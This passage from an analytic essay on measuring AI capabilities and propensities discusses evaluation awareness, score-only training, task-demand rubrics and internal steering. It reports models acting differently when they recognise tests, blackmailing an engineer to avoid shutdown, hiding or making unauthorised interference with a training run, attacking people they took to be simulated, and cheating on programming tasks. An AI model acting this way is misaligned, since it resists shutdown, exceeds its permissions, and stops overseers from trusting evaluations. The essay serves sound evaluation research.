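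Invented figures show how this could account for the improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 30 per cent of runs when it takes the task at face value, and never when it recognises a test of its conduct. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure an attack rate of 27 per cent. If the next version recognises nine in ten, the rate will fall to 3 per cent, although both versions would behave identically in real use. Goring's count of convictions had a similar flaw, since it partly measured how good a man was at avoiding arrest.

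A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated can push the rate the other way, because it may attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76 per cent of its real internal use, models reason that they are in a simulation. Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor is less reassuring if models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones.

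Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2 per cent of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers included that purpose. The question may, however, have suggested that the exercise had a hidden purpose. Summerfield and colleagues objected to this kind of evidence in 2025, arguing that a model which can sort transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations does not necessarily recognise its own situation.

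Anthropic now supplements behavioural evaluation with evidence from inside its models. As cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Clear signs of such influence appeared in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the model's safety scores for the effect.

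It isn't obvious whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect, but there is no sign in them that recognising a test made this model behave better. A more direct experiment would vary the clues that a scenario is a test while keeping the temptation the same, much as AISI varied the facts about the maintainer.

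### Training that improves only the score

Developers also train their models to behave better in situations like those in the tests. In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. *Teaching Claude why*, a later account by Anthropic, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

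Whether the perfect scores reflect better character depends on how a model got them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* by training older Claude models in several ways. One was to train them on examples of good responses to situations very similar to the test. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, or to 3 per cent if the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation (Clauday, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*).

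Another set of training examples looked quite different from the test. In these, the model advised a *user* who faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the score as much as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared the test scores with separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training on cases like those in the test had improved the test scores but not the audit results. The training in giving advice carried over to very different situations. Documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

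Two models could therefore have the same low rate of blackmail even though only one had become more scrupulous in general. The other might just have learned what to do in stories about being shut down. The test can't distinguish the two because it counts blackmail only in such stories. On Borsboom and colleagues' criterion, the score is then not a valid measure of scrupulousness, because narrow training can produce the same improvement. A low rate may have been reasonable evidence about a model's wider behaviour before anyone trained models on such stories. As in the Lucas critique, that relation stopped holding once developers acted on it.

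Training a model for a mathematics test can at least make it better at problems that users want solved, but hardly anyone will ever put a model in the blackmail story. The score on the blackmail test is useful only for what it implies about other situations, so training that improves the score without changing how the model behaves in them makes the test less useful without improving the model.

The audits are also behavioural tests, and a model may recognise them too. They are better evidence mainly because they cover situations unlike those in the training. Lynch and colleagues' scenario is a small example of why this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the models that never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test, but it interfered with a training run without permission in 13 of 20 trials. It did tell the team each time.

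Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training also carried over unevenly in Mythos 5, and that it may have affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct on long, difficult tasks. If so, how inclined the model is to respect other people's property depends on whether someone is asking for its opinion or it has been stuck on a problem for hours, and there is no single inclination for a test to measure. To predict what the model will do at work, a tester has to test it in the second situation.

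## Evaluations built from a stated theory of task demands

A tester can't put a model into every situation it will meet at work. With a theory of which features of a situation matter, she could test some situations and predict what the model will do in the rest. Economists hoped for something similar from structural models, but these often forecast no better than mechanical rules, so researchers have to test such a theory on cases they didn't use to build it. Theories of capabilities have had modest success in such tests, but the work on propensities is mostly still at the planning stage.

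### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as *dispositions*, properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if somebody hit it hard enough, even if nobody ever does. We could measure fragility by hitting similar glasses with increasing force and recording how often they break. We would need the idea that breaking depends on force, but we would not need to know the molecular structure of glass.

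They write a disposition as

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the hidden properties θ of the system. The tester keeps the system the same and varies π. Some features are *task demands*, which make the behaviour harder to carry out, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. Others are *incentives*, which make the system more or less inclined to try, such as a hint that nobody is watching. The probability changes with demands if the disposition is a capability, and with incentives if it is a propensity.

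The definition separates demands from incentives, but one feature of a task can be both. If a model has failed at a task for hours, the task is hard, and that difficulty also gives the model a stronger reason to break the rules. Difficulty can also hide an inclination, as may have happened when GPT-5.5 attacked no outsiders in AISI's simulated challenges. To measure any inclination to attack them, a tester would have to make the attack easy enough for the model to succeed whenever it tried.

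Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps. The tester first defines the system being tested, because a model behaves differently with a safety filter than without one. She then names the features of the situation that she expects to affect the behaviour. Next, she scores every task on each feature before testing any model, so that a task doesn't count as difficult just because models fail it. Finally, she varies the features, repeats each test and estimates how the probability of the behaviour changes.

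Voudouris and colleagues give two illustrations, neither with any data. For arithmetic, the tester would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result might be the largest number of steps at which a system still nearly always succeeds. For honesty, the tester would vary how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent the user's need seems and whether there are signs of monitoring. But Voudouris and colleagues propose to count the cases where a model gives forbidden advice. A model can do that while being perfectly honest, so the count would not measure honesty.

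Proponents of these evaluations mainly hope to extrapolate from them. Engineers can estimate a material's breaking point from how it behaves under safe loads. A tester might likewise estimate how well a model would do a dangerous task from its results on harmless ones. This works only if the harmless and dangerous tasks share the demands that matter, and if the curve relating demands to performance keeps its shape beyond the tested range.

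### From a rubric to an ability

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had already tried something like this for capabilities, with data. They wrote 18 *rubrics*, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5+", with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy sums in one question, for example, make a mistake more likely than a single sum does, but require no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating records how likely a guess is to fail, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

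OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The team ran 15 language models on all the questions. To estimate a model's logical ability, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than logic, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level of logical demand. The estimated ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

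An invented model might have these results:

| Logical demand | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 88 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 27 |

Suppose a model's answers to test questions give it an ability of 4 in logic and 5 in both comprehension and arithmetic. A hotel wants to use the model to calculate refunds from a cancellation policy. The rubrics put a typical case at level 3 for logic, 3 for comprehension and 2 for arithmetic. All three demands are below the model's abilities, so it will probably succeed, and if it fails, logic is the most likely reason. If the hotel adds further exceptions to the policy's existing exceptions, the logical demand may rise to 5. The hotel should then expect the model to fail most cases, even though the arithmetic is no harder, and it could not have predicted this from an average score on a reasoning benchmark.

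An ability estimated this way also depends less on the choice of questions than an average does. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model got 62 per cent of the questions selected for natural science right, and had an ability of 4.3. If a benchmark contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change. By contrast, the "temperature" of 62.5 per cent for Voudouris and colleagues' cup of tea would change with a different set of objects.

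The estimates are less reliable for strong models, which still answer many level 5 questions correctly. To complete these models' curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model would fail at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability estimate well above 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption.

The ratings can help explain results that seem to conflict. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in *Nature*, discusses in its supplement whether language models can reason. One DeepSeek model scored 61.8 per cent on the easy half of a set of olympiad problems and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. The easy problems are mostly around level 3 for reasoning and more of the hard ones are at level 4, which is about where this model starts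 to fail. It is therefore more useful to ask how much reasoning the model can manage than whether it can reason. But a fall of 48 points is large for a difference of less than one level. In the invented example, a whole level lowers the score by at most about 24 points, so the real curve must be much steeper or the hard problems must be harder in other ways too.

### How well the ratings predict

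For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a statistical program that combines many decision trees, to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model they trained on the full text. They later added a much simpler comparison, in which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

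The scores below are the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.729 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.704 |
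| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the trained language model did as well as the ratings. The ratings did better on questions from new sources, which is where Koopmans expected theory to help. Their probabilities were also more trustworthy, and on new benchmarks were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model and 9 for the single rating.

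The last column makes the result less impressive. On new benchmarks, predictions based only on GPT-4o's judgement of how hard a question looked improved on guessing by about four fifths as much as predictions based on all 19 ratings. The detailed theory therefore added only about a fifth of the total improvement.

The supplement also reports a more direct test of the theory, which replaces the random forest with a simple formula. The formula converts the gap between each ability and the matching demand into a probability, then averages the probabilities, giving extra weight to low ones. The best version scored 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the forest on familiar tasks and 0.729 for the single difficulty rating. The ratings are evidently informative, but much of the forest's success comes from learning how to combine them, which the theory does not specify.

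Predictions were also worse for the stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84 per cent of the whole set correctly. To keep up with improving models, they propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated "5+" into levels from 5 to 10.

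### Who chose the scales?

The team used its judgement to select and adapt the scales from earlier lists of abilities in human psychology, animal research and AI research. Another team might have divided up these abilities differently, so Zhou and colleagues also tried two existing classifications, Bloom's six levels of educational goals and a list of six common uses of language models. On new benchmarks these scored only 0.582 and 0.558. This is some evidence that the choice of scales matters, although neither classification was designed to predict a model's mistakes.

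However, good predictions don't show that all the chosen abilities exist. The random forest scored 0.742 on new benchmarks with just six of the 19 ratings, almost the same as with all 19. Some scales also overlap heavily, and two pairs correlate above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues want to keep the full set because different ratings matter for different models and benchmarks. That is a sensible reason, but the predictions still hardly test whether, say, critical thinking is a separate ability. Similarly, BMI predicts deaths in a population but is not a good measure of one person's body fat.

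### Ratings made by a language model

Five people also rated a sample of questions and discussed them until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index for which 0.7 usually counts as good, though its ratings occasionally differed widely from theirs. For example, the people thought a question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o put it at level 4.

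A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4o gives high ratings to questions that it would itself get wrong, so that its ratings would in effect predict its own failures. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. But when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, and the average score on new benchmarks hardly changed, at 0.739. Even ratings from a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.714.

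This mostly answers the objection about GPT-4o. All three raters learned from similar text, so they may share mistaken ideas about what is difficult. But their agreement with people suggests that such mistakes are not large on these questions. Such mistakes could matter more for harder questions, which people would also struggle to rate.

### Do the levels mean the same thing?

Zhou and colleagues based the levels on how many people could answer a question. Each step up a scale is meant to reduce that number to about a tenth. If this were true of every scale, a model with level 4 knowledge and level 4 comprehension would be equally far along both.

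In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked this using questions that people had already answered, including some from international school tests and the UK Biobank health study. The people in those studies were not typical of the world's population, so the team asked language models to estimate how many people worldwide would succeed. The team then calculated how quickly success falls as the rated level rises.

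| Scale | Fall in success per level (times) | Fall over two levels (times) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for all scales | 10 | 100 |
| Length of the task | 32 | 1,024 |
| Attention | 17 | 289 |
| Judging one's own thinking | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about 1 |

Questions rated higher on the comprehension and expression scale were hardly more difficult for people. An ability of 4 on one scale therefore can't be compared directly with an ability of 4 on another, although a chart of a model's abilities may lead readers to compare them this way. This doesn't affect the forest's predictions, because its decision trees use only the order of the levels on each scale, not the distances between them.

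The recalibration also has problems. As a check, Romero and colleagues gave the language models one group's results and asked them to estimate the results for everyone who had taken the same test. On a set of reasoning questions, the models were off by 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points if everyone was assumed to do as well as the group. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.5 and 0.7, while the group's unadjusted results correlated with them at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made things worse.

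Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the exact factors are doubtful. Still, they range from about 1 to 32, so the right value is unlikely to be 10 for every scale.

### What thermometers had

Voudouris and colleagues accept that first theories of what makes tasks difficult will be partly wrong, but they point out that thermometers improved while scientists still had mistaken theories of heat. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and calls the process *epistemic iteration*. People start from a belief they know is imperfect and use what they learn from it to correct it.

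Early thermometer makers had a problem much like that of AI testers. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. The choice of liquid affected the readings. If we mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into 100 equal parts, they agree at both ends. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26.

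In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without first settling what heat was. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air, so he preferred air. Measurements like these, made without a good theory of heat, helped to produce one. William Thomson later defined temperature by the laws of thermodynamics, without relying on any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

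The fixed points needed correcting too. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc heated water to about 112 degrees without boiling it, after removing the dissolved air. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above boiling water rather than the water itself, because the steam's temperature was steadier.

Benchmarks have few fixed points of this kind. A stored copy of an old model is perhaps the closest thing, since it should give much the same results on a test in ten years. Epoch AI anchors its capability index to two commercial models, which nobody can run on new tests once their developers withdraw them. Developers also train models for the tests that people care about, whereas using water as a standard doesn't change its boiling point.

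Desai and colleagues' comparison of reasoning benchmarks showed that benchmarks have done poorly on a version of Regnault's test as well. Thermometer makers also had good reason to think there was one quantity to measure, because objects left in contact settle at the same temperature. There is no comparable reason to think that reasoning is one quantity.

A poor measure can therefore become a good one, but only if people test it in ways it could fail and revise it when it does. Anthropologists refined their head measurements for decades but kept the idea of fixed racial types. The scales of task demands have a better chance of becoming good measures if somebody now rewrites the comprehension rubric.

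### Changing a model from the inside

Voudouris and colleagues say that a tester can measure a disposition without looking inside the system. She can find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why. But Borsboom and colleagues' criterion also requires the attribute to cause the scores, which correlations can't establish. With language models, researchers can change something inside the model and see which scores change.

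A model represents text as lists of numbers. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that appears with some topic or manner, then strengthen or weaken it while the model is running. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o to give bad advice, each in one narrow area such as health or car maintenance. These versions also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The team found a pattern that, in ordinary text, appears with quotations from morally dubious characters. The original GPT-4o gave harmful answers when they strengthened this pattern, and the badly trained versions gave fewer when they weakened it.

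Anthropic researchers reported a similar result in 2026 for a pattern associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened it, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening a pattern associated with calm had the opposite effect.

These experiments show that answers to quite different questions can have a common cause inside a model, which no table of scores can show. But the cause need not match the propensity a test is named after. Desperation affected both blackmail and cheating at programming, which a tester would normally count as separate propensities. The experiments also do not show that two different models get different blackmail scores because one is more desperate than the other. Borsboom and colleagues' criterion would require that too if we wanted to use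 the test to compare models.

Changing a pattern may also have side effects. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues made models less flattering or less malicious by pushing against the matching patterns, but this also lowered the models' MMLU scores. The same problem arises in Koopmans's example if rainfall also keeps shoppers at home. If the change affects the score by a second route, we can't credit the whole effect to the pattern we meant to change.

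There is less evidence of this kind for broad capabilities, and it does not favour a single ability called reasoning. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took models without special training in reasoning and switched on patterns for separate steps, such as checking a result or backtracking. When a trained model chose which pattern to use and when, this closed much of the gap to reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks. "Reasoning" may therefore be a convenient name for several mechanisms and the ability to use each at the right time.

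In a stronger test, researchers would state in advance which scores should change. If they think they have found a pattern for honesty, strengthening it should improve scores on several unrelated honesty tests by predictable amounts and leave arithmetic scores unchanged. If arithmetic scores fall or only one honesty score improves, they have found something other than a pattern for honesty.

### Running the same month twice

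Economists can rarely experiment on a whole economy, and they observe only one history, but researchers can copy a language model exactly, restart it from the same point and change one thing. Being able to do this would have removed much of the difficulty in Koopmans's market. Suppose an economist could rerun the month in which the demand shock was +10, the supply shock was −10, the price was 50 and the quantity was 60, this time with a tax of 10 on sellers. The same shocks would give a price of 55 and a quantity of 55. She could then divide the change in quantity by the change in price to get −1, the true slope of demand, without rainfall data or any assumption about how the shocks vary.

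AISI did something close to this when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. A model's answers vary by chance even from the same starting point, so AISI needed many runs, but it could do as many as it could pay for. Kutasov and colleagues intervened earlier, by changing the training.

As Koopmans stressed, economists have the advantage of knowing from the inside how people make decisions. AI testers have much less of this kind of knowledge about models. They could not have predicted from their own sense of difficulty which chemistry questions chatbots would get wrong, and they can't rely on the reasons a model gives for its actions. So although testers can measure the effect of a change more easily than economists can, they have less to help them decide which changes to try.

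A thousand runs of one model also provide less evidence than tests of a thousand people would. Researchers can learn a great deal about that model from them, but the next model may respond differently. Outside researchers usually can't alter a commercial model's internals or repeat its training, so they have to rely on developers for the most informative experiments.
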